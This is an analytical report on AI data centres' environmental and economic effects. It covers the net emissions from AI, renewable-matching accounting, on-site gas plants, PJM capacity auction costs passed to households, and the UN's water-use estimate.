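Some of the savings would have happened without AI, so AI should be credited only with the improvement over existing tools. Grid operators can already fit power lines with sensors that show when cold or windy weather lets the lines carry more electricity, typically 20% to 30% above the normal limit. AI helps operators decide how to use the extra capacity, but the IEA notes that the sensors don't necessarily need it. Ordinary software also plans delivery routes and controls boilers.

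Lower costs can also lead people to consume more, a rebound like the one in AI's own electricity use. Suppose an autonomous car uses 10% less energy per kilometre. If its owner can now work or sleep on the way and travels 12% further, total energy use rises slightly. Much of the rebound may come from economic growth. The IEA thinks AI-driven growth could raise energy demand in 2035 by 1% to 4%. At today's carbon intensity, that would add roughly 350 to 1,400 million tonnes of CO2. The low end matches the data centres' own emissions, and the high end would cancel the whole potential saving. The effect should be counted even though a cleaner energy system would reduce those figures and the extra wealth would have value of its own.

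Stern and colleagues say they excluded rebounds because these are uncertain and hard to predict, and because some could be positive, for example if the energy AI saves went to machines that capture carbon. This is fair, but they then say that the benefits would probably be significantly larger if positive rebounds were included, without making the same allowance for negative ones.

Modest assumptions can eliminate the net saving. If the world achieves half of the reduction the IEA considers possible, it saves 700 million tonnes. If 30% of that would have happened anyway, AI's contribution falls to 490 million. If rebounds cancel 30% of the remainder, about 343 million are left, slightly less than the 350 million from data centres. Both 30% figures are illustrations, since nobody has good global values for either, but they raise the break-even point from a quarter of the possible reduction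 to about half.

Oil and gas companies also use AI to find new deposits and extract more from existing ones. In an IEA case that Khattak describes, AI lowers the full cost of new deepwater projects by up to 10%. Some projects that would have lost money then become worth building. Burning a barrel of oil emits about 0.43 tonnes of CO2, so if AI led the world to burn an extra million barrels a day, around 1% of current consumption, it would add 157 million tonnes a year, almost half of the projected emissions from data centres. Consumption rises by less than the new fields produce, because their cheap oil partly displaces oil from other fields. AI also helps these companies find methane leaks, and the emissions avoided should count in its favour.

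More than one company can claim the same emissions saving, even when the saving is real. If AI helps a shipping line burn less fuel, the shipping line reports lower emissions, and the AI supplier may advertise the same reduction as its own contribution. illuminem, a sustainability website, warns that AI's climate promise could remain "an overhyped offset". The comparison fits because in both cases a company points to reductions elsewhere while its own emissions continue.

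### What data would settle the question

AI companies do not publish a breakdown of their electricity use, which is the easiest gap in the evidence to fill. If they reported the electricity used by the small tools behind most climate claims separately from the rest, readers could see whether the savings depend on the largest data centres.

Measuring the savings requires trials like the one in the two cooled buildings. An operator can run the AI controls in some weeks and the best conventional software in others, then compare energy use after adjusting for the weather. A delivery company can make the same comparison by using AI for only half of its vans. Researchers would need results from failures as well as successes. They would also need several years of data, because a system that saves 13% in its first months may save much less once the engineers who installed it have left.

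To turn trials into a global figure, analysts also need to know how many sites use each tool and what happened to total output, traffic and energy use afterwards. Policies for open electricity data currently cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. If Stern and colleagues released their data, others could test how much their result depends on the grades. For oil and gas, it would help to know how many extra barrels companies attribute to AI and which projects they approved because of it.

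Even with full disclosure, researchers could only estimate how faster economic growth from AI affects emissions. Trials can measure how AI changes the emissions of a building or a fleet, but researchers can't compare the world economy with an identical one that doesn't use AI.

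## Whether data centres can run on clean power

AI would pass its break-even point easily if its data centres emitted no CO2, and Stiell told the industry to invest in renewables. Four of its biggest companies, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, each report that they already match 100% of the electricity they use with renewable energy. If Guterres meant this kind of matching when he asked for every data centre to run on renewables by 2030, all four have, by their own accounts, met his target years early. Yet coal and gas still supply more than half of data centres' power worldwide, and all four companies' total emissions are rising.

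### What a company can buy

The cheapest way to claim renewable power is to buy certificates. The owner of a wind or solar farm receives one for each megawatt-hour it generates and can sell it separately from the electricity. A company whose data centre sits on a coal-heavy grid can buy enough of these "unbundled" certificates to report its consumption as renewable, even though its power supply has not changed.

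A power purchase agreement does more, because the company promises to buy a plant's output for many years, often before construction starts, and the developer uses that promise to borrow the money to build. Google signed agreements for more than 12 GW of new clean capacity in 2025 (Brandt, 2026, *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*). Once built, these plants should generate about 48 TWh a year, roughly as much as Greece uses. Google used 43.6 TWh in 2025 (New Project Media, *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*). The plants contracted in 2025 could therefore cover all of Google's consumption at that year's level, but its consumption had grown by 37% in a year and would double in a little over two years at that pace.

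Companies can also build and own power plants. Google bought a renewable energy developer for $4.75 billion, according to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026). Companies can pay for batteries, which store midday solar power for the evening, or schedule flexible work, such as some model training, for when clean power is plentiful.

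Guterres's renewables-only target rules out nuclear power, while the Antalya pledge's wording would allow it, and arguably also gas with carbon capture. The US Senate Environment and Public Works Committee published a letter to Meta that describes 90% carbon capture as proven. That capture rate would cut an average American gas plant's emissions from 0.44 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour to about 0.04. But according to the same letter, gas power can be as carbon-intensive as coal if the supplier does not control methane leaks, and equipment at the power plant cannot stop leaks from wells or pipelines.

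### Annual and hourly matching

Suppose a data centre draws a steady 100 MW, or 2,400 MWh a day. Its owner signs a contract with a solar farm that produces 300 MW for eight hours each day, also 2,400 MWh. The two totals are equal at the end of the year, so the owner can claim 100% renewable power under annual matching.

While the sun shines, however, the data centre can use only 100 of the 300 MW, or 800 MWh a day. Other customers use the remaining 1,600 MWh, and for the other sixteen hours the data centre runs on whatever the grid supplies. Under hourly matching, clean power counts only if a plant on the same grid generates it in the hour when the data centre uses it, so the owner scores 33%. If average gas plants supply the other sixteen hours, they emit about 257,000 tonnes of CO2 a year to do so. The owner does not have to include any of these emissions in an annual claim.

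Defenders of annual matching argue that surplus solar power goes to other users, and that if it lets a gas plant elsewhere on the grid shut down at noon, it avoids about as much CO2 as the data centre causes at night. This is reasonable on a grid that still burns gas at noon. Where solar farms already meet midday demand, more panels mostly displace power from other panels, so annual matching avoids less CO2 as a region builds more solar power.

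Batteries close much of the gap:

| Equipment | Clean power the data centre uses per day | Hourly match |
|---|---|---|
| Solar farm alone | 800 MWh | 33% |
| With a battery that delivers 400 MWh each night | 1,200 MWh | 50% |
| With a battery that stores the whole surplus and loses 10% of it | 2,240 MWh | 93% |

A solar farm about 7% larger would make up for the losses and bring the match to 100%, as long as every day is sunny. To get through three dark days in a row, the owner would need 7,200 MWh of storage, four and a half times the nightly requirement, which makes the last few per cent of the match by far the most expensive.

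Google publishes both measures. It has matched its annual use in full for nine years, but ESG Dive reports that on average only about 65% of its electricity was carbon-free in 2025, down from 66% the year before. Some sites do much better, including the data centre in Mesa, Arizona, which runs on 86% clean electricity, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).

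Google's electricity use grew so fast that the amount that was not carbon-free still rose, from roughly 11 TWh in 2024 to 15 TWh in 2025. Yet Google reported a 2% fall in its operational emissions, which it calculates from its power contracts. If gas plants generated those 15 TWh, they emitted about 6.7 million tonnes of CO2, more than twice the roughly 2.8 million tonnes that Google's figures imply for purchased electricity. The reported fall follows the current rules, but it does not reliably show how emissions from power stations changed.

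### Whether the power is new

A contract is additional if it brings about clean generation that would not otherwise exist. Certificates from an old wind farm usually fail this test, since the farm would keep running without them.

Microsoft has acted on the distinction by pausing purchases of "non-additional, unbundled" certificates to spend the money on new supply, according to its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026). Its reported emissions from purchased electricity then rose from about 0.3 to 2.6 million tonnes, or from nearly 2% of its total to 13%. That rise accounts for more than half of the increase in its total emissions for the year. Part of it came from data centre growth, and part from existing emissions that the certificates had kept out of the reported figure. Microsoft's record now looks worse but is more accurate. S&P Global (2026) notes that critics had long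 called buying such certificates "greenwashing".

Long-term contracts for new plants are much better evidence, but they don't settle the matter, because a solar farm that Google finances might have found another buyer. Fewer businesses have signed wind and solar contracts this year, and John Powers, formerly of Schneider Electric, told Trellis in *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* that one reason is that data centre demand has raised prices. If a technology company outbids a supermarket for a solar farm, its contract pays for a new plant that would have been built anyway. There is a stronger case that a contract adds clean power that would not otherwise exist when the company pays for something other buyers avoid, such as a first-of-its-kind geothermal plant.

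A power source can meet the test of additionality or hourly matching without meeting the other. An old hydroelectric dam could match a data centre's use in every hour of the year without adding any clean power to the grid. A new solar farm on another continent would meet the additionality test by adding clean power, but it could not supply the data centre at any hour. Stiell called for additionality when he asked for new clean generation as demand grows. The pledge's four actions do not require either test.

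### The dispute over the reporting rules

Most large companies count their emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of voluntary standards that some disclosure laws also rely on. The protocol sorts emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers what a company emits directly, for example from its own generators. Scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity and heat it buys, and Scope 3 covers those from the rest of its business, including suppliers.

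The Scope 2 rules date from 2015 and require two figures. The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the grids where the company operates. The market-based figure reflects the company's contracts and certificates, and is the one companies usually quote when they report progress. The rules already prevent some claims. Amazon reports matching 100% of its annual electricity use with clean power, but it also reports about 4 million tonnes of emissions from purchased electricity. This is probably because a global total lets a surplus in one country offset a shortfall in another, while the rules work market by market.

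In October 2025, the organisation put out for comment a revision that would require large companies to match their market-based claims hour by hour. The clean power would also have to be deliverable, meaning it could plausibly reach the place where the company uses it. For consumption without a matching contract, companies would have to use the emissions rate of the grid's unclaimed power, or a fossil-fuel rate if nobody had calculated one. The plan would exempt smaller organisations, phase in the rules over several years and protect existing long-term contracts. Companies without hourly meter data could use standard consumption profiles.

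The response was mostly hostile. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) records nearly 1,100 replies from 56 countries, most of them from companies, industry groups and consultants. Trellis reports that only 22% of all respondents, and 12% of businesses, strongly favoured hourly matching. Opponents feared it would discourage companies from buying clean power at all and be hard to administer and audit. Many also argued that the market-based method describes what a company buys, so it needs no physical link to what the company uses. Supporters replied that unless purchases are linked to consumption in time and place, corporate demand does little to finance the clean capacity that grids lack.

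Google, the clearest example of a large company that already works this way, began using hourly certificates in 2025. *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes the company's efforts to expand their use. Amazon and Meta have backed a different approach through the Emissions First Partnership, a group of companies formed in 2022 that wants to credit companies for the emissions their clean power projects avoid, wherever those projects are.

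That approach can often avoid more emissions, because it lets a company build on a dirtier grid than its own. A megawatt-hour of solar power avoids about 1.05 tonnes of CO2 if it replaces coal, compared with 0.44 tonnes if it replaces gas. Gavin McCormick of WattTime, a non-profit that measures power emissions, told Trellis that there are "cheap but more impactful options" than hourly matching. But avoided emissions always depend on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and a company could use a solar farm in India to justify continuing to burn gas at home.

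The fear of driving buyers away should be taken seriously for a small firm whose claim would fall from 100% to 33%. It is much less persuasive for companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres and employ teams of energy traders. The proposed exemptions would have spared most other companies.

The organisation is nevertheless reconsidering its approach. In July 2026 its standards board asked for more work on several alternative methods, and a technical group was due to start on them in September. Argus Media expected a second consultation before the end of the year and a final standard in 2027 (*GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms*, 2026). The Science Based Targets initiative, which assesses companies' climate targets, has also made hourly matching optional for now, but it will require major energy users to disclose how closely they match each hour (Wright,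 *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs*, 2026). Disclosure may be the more useful reform, since readers could then see a 100% claim and a 33% claim side by side.

### The companies against their own targets

The latest reports show faster growth in emissions than the five-year totals that Webber compared.

| Company | Rise in the latest year | Rise since the base year | Clean power | Main target |
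|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 18% | 81% since 2019 | 100% annual, about 65% hourly | Halve emissions and run on carbon-free power every hour by 2030 |
| Microsoft | 25% | 58% since fiscal 2020 | 100% annual | Remove more carbon than it emits by 2030 |
| Amazon | 16% | 58% since 2019 | 100% annual | Net zero by 2040 |
| Meta | 45% | more than 60% by 2024, before the latest rise | 100% annual | Net zero by 2030, under review |

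Google would have to cut emissions by about 72% from the 2025 level in five years to meet its 2030 target. Brandt, its sustainability chief, writes that its AI construction is "accelerating faster than the grid is decarbonizing".

Microsoft emitted 20.3 million tonnes in its 2025 fiscal year. It plans to pay others to remove carbon from the air, and the contracts it added in 2025 should remove more than 45 million tonnes over three decades, or about 1.5 million tonnes a year. Earlier contracts add to this, but the company would need to remove far more carbon or cut its emissions steeply to reach its goal on time.

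Amazon stresses that its emissions per dollar of revenue have fallen by 38% since 2019, but they rose by 3% in 2025, and total emissions reached 80.9 million tonnes. Its sustainability chief, Kara Hurst, expects the footprint to keep rising for years (McDonnell, 2026, *Amazon's rising carbon footprint 'not a one-year story,' CSO says*). In 2025, a group of Amazon employees called the company's renewable energy claim misleading, arguing in comments quoted by The Spokesman-Review that much of the electricity in its main American data centre regions comes from gas.

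Meta's rise in emissions is the steepest, Harder (2026) reports in *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%*. The company had also set interim targets to cut Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 42% from 2021 levels by 2031 and to keep Scope 3 emissions no higher than in 2021, according to GreenTech Lead's *Meta Platforms Sustainability Report 2025*. AI has since grown faster than Meta assumed when it made its pledges, Clancy (2026) reports in *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset*.

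Clean power at the data centres would not remove most of these reported emissions. Supply chains account for about 80% of Google's total and 76% of Amazon's. Google's supply chain emissions grew by 25% in 2025, partly because its suppliers in Asia rely on grids with little carbon-free power. Purchased electricity makes up just 5% of Amazon's footprint, partly because Amazon deducts its clean power contracts before it reports the figure.

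OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI publish much less, though OpenAI has given a figure for an average query. Anthropic and OpenAI both run models in Amazon's data centres, and Amazon includes the resulting emissions in its own total. Outsiders can't tell from that total how much carbon either developer is responsible for, or whether a particular model ran on clean power.

### Gas plants beside the data centre

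The on-site gas plants that Stiell criticised sit "behind the meter", so their power never crosses the public network. American developers can get permits for such projects and build them without approval from utilities or grid operators, according to a Bloomberg analysis published by Fortune (2026). This can save years. Gas can also supply power at any hour, which matters to owners who want their expensive chips running around the clock.

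David Pomerantz of the Energy and Policy Institute, a utility watchdog that promotes renewables, said that companies under pressure to get power fast are "sort of agnostic if it is clean or dirty". Most choose gas, which fuels about 80% of behind-the-meter supply, according to S&P Global. Meta's plans for two data centres, one in El Paso, prompted senators to write their letter asking why the company chose to rely mainly on gas. Brandt told Trellis that Google has not ruled out gas for new sites in the short term (*Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*).

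Global Energy Monitor, a non-profit that tracks energy projects, counted 189 GW of gas capacity in development for American data centres in mid-2026, up from 97 GW at the end of 2025, as Down To Earth reported. That is more than twice the record peak demand of Texas. But Jaffe (2026) reports that only 16.9 GW of it was under construction, and nearly a quarter of the projects have no start year, according to Global Energy Monitor. S&P Global counts more capacity in the first stages of construction, about 55 GW, but includes new capacity of all kinds beside data centres across North America. The two organisations probably define the start of construction differently.

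Many of the plants will never open. Turbine makers have orders through 2030. Human Progress quotes an estimate by the analyst Michael Thomas that only about 30% of proposed American gas projects have historically started operating. At that rate, about 57 GW of the planned 189 GW would be built. Down To Earth reports that the turbine shortage is also pushing some developers towards dirtier engines that they can get sooner.

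The emissions estimates need the same caution. Argus Media reports 662 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year from 74 projects with a total capacity of 143 GW. Even if every plant ran at full power all year, they would have to emit an average of about 0.53 tonnes per megawatt-hour to reach that total, well above the American average for gas, so the figure is best read as an upper limit. Bloomberg's analysis, which covers 126 GW, finds that US power sector emissions would likely rise by 20%, or about 300 million tonnes a year, nearly as much as the IEA projects for all the world's data centres in 2035. Unless the IEA's projection is badly wrong, most of these plants will not be built or will run much less than Bloomberg assumes. If 30% of them open, Bloomberg's analysis implies an increase of about 90 million tonnes a year.

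The plants already under construction give a firmer basis for judging how long the emissions will last. If the 16.9 GW run at 60% of capacity and emit 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, they will add about 36 million tonnes a year, or just over a billion tonnes over the 30-year payback period. Some may become backup plants once their data centres get a grid connection, which would reduce the total considerably, but no rule requires owners to make that change.

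### What could replace the gas

The price of a power plant matters little to an AI developer. Global Energy Monitor (2026) assumes that an efficient gas plant costs $2,000 per kilowatt to build, or $2 billion for 1 GW. The data centre it supplies costs $40 billion to $50 billion at the IEA's prices. If investors expect to earn 10% a year on the data centre, a year's delay costs them over $4 billion, twice the price of the gas plant. Developers can therefore afford to pay more for clean power but are very reluctant to wait for it.

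Nuclear power supplies carbon-free electricity at every hour, and technology companies have signed several kinds of deal for it. Microsoft agreed to buy power from Pennsylvania's Crane Clean Energy Center, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1, which closed in 2019. Its owner, Constellation, is restarting it. Google has a deal to restart a plant in Iowa and has broken ground on a small reactor project in Tennessee. In January 2026, Meta announced projects to keep existing plants running longer and develop new nuclear technology.

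Restarting a closed reactor adds clean supply, but very few closed reactors are in good enough condition. Extending a plant's life adds clean supply only if the plant would otherwise have closed. New reactors take a long time to build, and the two most recent at Vogtle, in Georgia, took about ten years. Smaller designs may prove faster, but developers have yet to show this at scale. Google has also agreed to buy 200 MW from a planned fusion plant, and Microsoft is working with the fusion company Helion. No fusion plant yet sells electricity, so data centres cannot count on either deal to replace gas this decade.

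Flexible demand could start much sooner, since it needs software and a willing customer more than construction. Training runs can pause and some agent tasks can wait until morning, but chatbot users expect an answer at once. Shifting demand to match solar output every day is expensive, however. In the 100 MW example, if the owner cut the load to 80 MW at night and raised it to 140 MW during the eight sunny hours, the hourly match would improve from 33% to 47%. But the site would need 40 MW of extra computing capacity, which would cost at least $1.6 billion at the IEA's prices and stand idle for most of the day. A battery could shift the same 320 MWh for about $50 million at an illustrative $150 per kilowatt-hour.

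Reducing a data centre's load makes more sense in rare emergencies. If a data centre can do this for a few dozen hours a year, when the grid is under most strain, the grid operator may be able to connect it before new lines and power stations are ready. The owner loses very little computing time and may no longer need an on-site gas plant.

Solar power with batteries is the most serious alternative to gas for the rest of this decade. Supplying 1 GW around the clock in a sunny region would take roughly 4.3 GW of panels and 16 GWh of batteries. With panels at $1,000 per kilowatt and the same battery price, that would cost about $6.7 billion. The gas plant would cost $2 billion to build and, at $25 of fuel per megawatt-hour, another $4.4 billion to fuel for 20 years. These are round, illustrative prices that leave out interest. Including it would favour gas, because the owner pays for fuel later.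 Even so, choosing solar would add only about a tenth to the cost of the whole project.

Once developers have land and permits, they can often build solar farms and batteries within a year or two, while the wait for a gas turbine is five years. Gas is therefore quicker mainly for developers who have already secured turbines. Land is an obstacle because the panels would cover more than 80 square kilometres, and the Trump administration has made solar permits harder to get. A site in a cloudy region would need wind power, a grid connection or far more storage.

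Data centres still need another source of power during long dark spells. One option is to build a gas plant but use it only as a backup. If it ran for a tenth of the hours, it would emit about a tenth as much CO2 as a plant that ran constantly. That would fall short of Guterres's target and of Google's goal of carbon-free power at every hour, but it would avoid most of the emissions without waiting for new reactors. Many new sites in sunny or windy places look able to match 90% of their electricity use with clean power, hour by hour, by 2030. It is not realistic to expect every data centre in the world to reach 100% by then, since Google has reached only 65% after years of trying.

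## Who pays for the electricity grid and the water

A data centre that runs entirely on clean power can still raise its neighbours' electricity bills because it needs power lines, substations and reserve power stations. In many places it also needs water. According to eNCA, Stiell said in Antalya that "we cannot ask people to accept higher bills" in exchange for promises about the future. Stiell was assuming that data centres raise bills, and in the largest American electricity market they now do. Across the US as a whole, though, growing demand was usually associated with lower rates until 2024.

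### How one large customer changes everyone's rates

Part of every electricity bill pays for fixed costs, such as pylons, transformers and the debt on power stations, which stay the same however much power people use. Suppose these costs are $1 billion a year and customers use 10 million megawatt-hours (MWh), so that each MWh carries $100 of fixed costs. A new data centre then uses another 2 million MWh, and the utility has to spend more each year to serve it.

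| Extra fixed costs per year | Total fixed costs | Cost per MWh, spread over 12 million MWh |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1.1 billion | $92 |
| $200 million | $1.2 billion | $100 |
| $400 million | $1.4 billion | $117 |

The data centre adds 20% to sales, so it can add up to 20%, or $200 million, to fixed costs before other customers pay more. A utility with spare capacity will probably spend less than that to serve it, but one whose lines and power stations are already full may well spend more. The same data centre could therefore lower rates in one state and raise them in another.

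### The capacity auctions in PJM

PJM Interconnection runs the grid for more than 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. Its territory includes the data centre cluster in Northern Virginia. PJM runs a market in electricity and also holds capacity auctions, in which power plant owners sell a promise that their plants will be available when the grid is under most strain. All the winning plants in an area normally get the same price, and customers share the cost.

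The price in PJM's December 2025 capacity auction reached its legal cap of $333.44 per megawatt per day, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *PJM capacity auction signals higher electricity costs in 2026* (2025). PJM bought 134,479 MW, which was 6,623 MW less than it needed, at a cost of about $16.4 billion a year. A price $100 higher would add $4.9 billion a year, and households would pay their share of it even if they used no more power.

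In its *Market Monitor Report* (2026), Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, attributes $29.4 billion of this cost over the last four auctions, or 46% of the total, to data centres. Much of that money has yet to appear on bills, because the two latest auctions pay for capacity between June 2027 and May 2029.

Some of the cost is already in wholesale power prices. Power in PJM cost $114.50 per MWh in the first half of 2026, and the market monitor calculates that it would have cost $103.40 without data centres' effect on capacity prices. A household that uses 10 MWh a year would pay about $111 more a year, or $9 a month, if its supplier passed on the whole difference. The monitor's estimate leaves out any effect of data centres on the price of electricity itself or on transmission costs (Utility Dive, 2026).

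Data centres do not explain most of the recent rise, however. Wholesale power cost $38 per MWh more than a year earlier, and $23 of that came from the price of electricity itself, which was exceptionally high in January. Total demand grew by only 2.5%, so weather and fuel prices probably mattered more than demand growth. Transmission added only $1, so bills would have risen almost as much if companies had paid for all their own grid upgrades, as the World Resources Institute wants. But customers will spend decades paying for lines ordered today.

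The monitor may also have attributed somewhat too much to data centres. Without them, capacity prices would have been lower and some owners might have closed their plants, which would have pushed prices back up. High prices are also meant to attract new plants, which should eventually make capacity cheaper. But according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), PJM said in May that its present market design cannot secure enough capacity because the auctions fix a price for only one year, a small part of the time a new gas plant takes to pay for itself. Customers are therefore paying scarcity prices without getting enough new supply.

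Consumers are also paying for data centres that may never open. Utility Dive reported that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion the monitor attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction was for sites not yet built. PJM has to buy capacity in advance, so it must plan for future customers, but when its forecasts include speculative projects, everyone pays for them. In November 2026, the monitor and consumer advocates from several states asked PJM to delay its next auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast. They warned that going ahead in December could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

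### Why rates had often fallen

The best-known evidence on the other side is *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and Barbose, 2025), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The paper compares states between 2019 and 2024. Average prices, adjusted for inflation, fell in the states where demand grew fastest, while prices generally rose in states where demand shrank. The American Public Power Association reports that the relationship held up in the laboratory's statistical tests.

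This could reflect where data centres are built, since developers prefer places where power is already cheap. *Have data centers raised your electric bill* (2026) tried to correct for that and still found that data centres had modestly lowered average US rates between 2015 and 2024. The paper comes from the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its funding from utilities.

Both findings are consistent with the table above if most utilities had spare capacity. But both periods end in 2024, and PJM's customers only began paying the higher capacity prices in June 2025. The average price can also fall without lowering household bills. If the first 10 million MWh sell at $100 per MWh and a data centre negotiates a price of $60 for another 2 million, the average drops to $93, but the other customers still pay $100.

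The laboratory's 2026 update, which Utility Dive summarised, found that average US rates rose 2.6% more than inflation in 2025. They are now 3% above their 2019 level in real terms, so nearly all of that increase came in a single year. Without adjusting for inflation, household rates have risen by 33% since 2019 and industrial rates by 27%. These figures do not isolate the effect of data centres. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University also draws on the laboratory's work but is more worried. Its *Electricity Affordability and Load Growth* argues that rising demand, including from data centres, is worsening existing pressures on prices, such as storm damage and wildfire costs. In a set of slides, *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices*, Wiser (2025) wrote that the effect of this growth on prices "could go either way".

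Stiell's claim has been right for PJM since the middle of 2025, but it is wrong as a general rule because the effect depends on how much spare capacity the grid has and what the data centre pays.

Ireland's grid is under even more pressure. Data centres took 21% of its metered electricity in 2023, more than all urban households, according to UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), a press release about a UN University report. The grid operator has paused new approvals around Dublin until 2028. A 21% share means data centres add about 27% to the electricity sold to everyone else, so Ireland's fixed costs could have grown by a quarter without raising the average rate. Irish households have lost out if those costs grew by more than that, but the demand figures alone don't show whether they did. The pause at least limits how much new grid other customers might have to pay for.

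### Making data centres pay

The most direct remedy is a special tariff that puts very large customers in their own rate class. In the example with $400 million of extra costs, a regulator could charge the data centre the full amount, which works out to $200 per MWh, and everyone else would still pay $100. If the data centre also contributed to the cost of the existing grid, other customers' rates would fall.

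The tariff has to cover the possibility that the data centre never opens. The utility would then have $1.4 billion of fixed costs and only its original 10 million MWh of sales, so the rate would rise to $140 per MWh. Minimum payments address this risk by charging developers for most of the power they reserve, whether they use it or not. For example, under a tariff that Ohio's utility regulator approved in July 2025, new large data centres served by AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of their reserved power for up to 12 years. A minimum payment is worth little if the developer goes bankrupt, so utilities may also want a deposit or a guarantee from a parent company.

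Tariffs are the most enforceable of these remedies, because a customer who refuses to pay can lose its connection. But a state tariff usually covers what the local utility spends on a data centre and does not undo the effect on capacity prices across 13 states. Monitoring Analytics wants PJM to move data centres from the main auction to a separate one, so that they would pay for their own capacity.

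In August 2026, PJM asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power markets, to approve a new rule for customers of 50 MW or more. From June 2027, those that did not secure their own capacity would have to cut their use when the grid was under strain, for example in a heatwave, and PJM would no longer buy capacity for them. In *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*, an article for an Illinois consumer group, Chilsen (2026) welcomes this as a reversal, since PJM's board had first wanted to keep such customers in the auction. But data centres could still claim compensation for cutting their use, and each state would decide which customers paid it.

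PJM also proposed a "backstop" auction to pay for new power plants. It said the plan would succeed only if states stopped the costs from shifting to ordinary customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). FERC ordered PJM to justify its rules for large customers, but consumer advocates from five states complained that the order did not address who pays for upgrades to the wider network of long-distance power lines (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

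On 4 March 2026, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, OpenAI and xAI signed the *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* at the White House. The pledge (White House, 2026) commits them to "build, bring, or buy" new power supply for their data centres and to pay for every grid upgrade the sites need. They also promise to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay those rates "whether they use the electricity or not". The other two commitments concern local jobs and making backup generators available in emergencies.

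The White House promise is far more specific about costs than the Antalya pledge, and it also requires new or additional power plants. But the plants do not have to be clean, so a company could fully keep the promise by building a gas plant at its data centre.

President Trump's proclamation, *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (Federal Register, 2026), declares that the commitments put national policy into effect, but it contains no penalty and does not direct any agency to check what the companies do. The promise becomes enforceable when a company signs a contract with a utility or a state regulator approves the separate rates. Timing is also a problem. If a data centre opens in 2028 and the power plant meant to supply it opens in 2032, the company may pay for both and still drive up capacity prices for four years.

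In July the administration opened the pledge to governors, state legislators, developers and power companies. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the pledge would now cover 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses (EPA, 2026). That figure reflects how many customers the signatories serve, not how much those customers will save. Bringing in the states could still matter, because their regulators can turn the promise into electricity tariffs.

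| Remedy | Costs it deals with | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| State tariff with minimum payments | The local utility's spending on the data centre | The utility and the state regulator |
| PJM's plan for customers of 50 MW or more | Capacity for data centres that bring none of their own | PJM, if FERC approves the plan |
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | New power supply and grid upgrades | Nobody, until the terms are in a contract or tariff |
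| Antalya AI Pledge | Infrastructure costs, allocated "appropriately" | Nobody |

### What the UN's water figure counts

The most widely quoted estimate of data centres' water footprint comes from the United Nations University. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the footprint will grow from 4.5 trillion litres in 2025 to 9.3 trillion in 2030. The 2030 amount would meet the minimum domestic needs of all 1.3 billion people in sub-Saharan Africa for a year.

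Aczel and colleagues estimated the water needed to generate data centres' electricity, but news reports, including AFP's from Antalya, present it as water that the data centres themselves consume. Most of this water evaporates at power stations and reservoirs far from the computers. The estimate covers all data centres, not only those that run AI. It works out at about 10 litres per kilowatt-hour, several times what a typical coal or gas plant loses in cooling. Evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs and water used by bioenergy crops probably account for much of the difference.

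The comparison with Africa also uses a very low standard of need. Dividing 9.3 trillion litres among 1.3 billion people gives each person about 20 litres a day, enough for drinking, cooking and basic washing but a small fraction of what a European household uses. The world takes roughly 4,000 trillion litres of fresh water a year from rivers, lakes and aquifers, mostly for farming. The forecast for data centres is about 0.2% of that.

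Water shortages are local, so the global total is a poor guide to the harm. A litre saved in rainy Norway does nothing for a dry town in Mexico. Suppose a data centre with 100 MW of computers evaporates 1.5 litres for each kilowatt-hour they use. It would evaporate 3.6 million litres a day, about as much as 24,000 people use at home at 150 litres each. A large river could supply that with no noticeable effect, but in a desert town of 50,000 people it would add nearly half again to household water use.

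UNRIC's release describes Querétaro, in Mexico, where new data centres are drawing on local water supplies during long droughts. It also mentions Uruguay, where plans for a water-intensive data centre coincided with a 2023 drought that left Montevideo's tap water unsafe to drink. The data centre had not been built, so it did not cause the shortage, but residents understandably objected to a large new user. If companies published each site's monthly water use, local people would have much more useful information than a global total gives them.

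### Saving water takes electricity

Evaporating water removes heat efficiently, so data centres that use this method need relatively little electricity for cooling. Dry cooling, the alternative, pushes the heat into the air with fans and chillers. It uses almost no water on site but takes more electricity.

If dry cooling raised the power usage effectiveness (PUE) of a site with the same 100 MW of computers from 1.15 to 1.3, cooling and other overheads would use twice as much electricity. Each year, the site would save 1.3 billion litres of water and use an extra 131,000 MWh of electricity. If average gas plants supplied that electricity, they would emit about 58,000 tonnes of CO2.

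Some of the water use would also move to the power stations. At 10 litres per kilowatt-hour, the average implied by Aczel and colleagues, generating the extra electricity would use up the whole 1.3 billion litres. Generating it from wind or solar would use very little. Dry cooling can still be the right choice when the power comes from a wetter region, because it reduces demand on the local water supply.

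Saving water by using chillers also affects electricity bills. Chillers use the most power on the hottest afternoons, when households are running their air conditioning and the grid may have little spare power. A data centre that uses them can therefore add to the peak demand that PJM buys capacity to meet, unless it has batteries or can slow its computers for a few hours.

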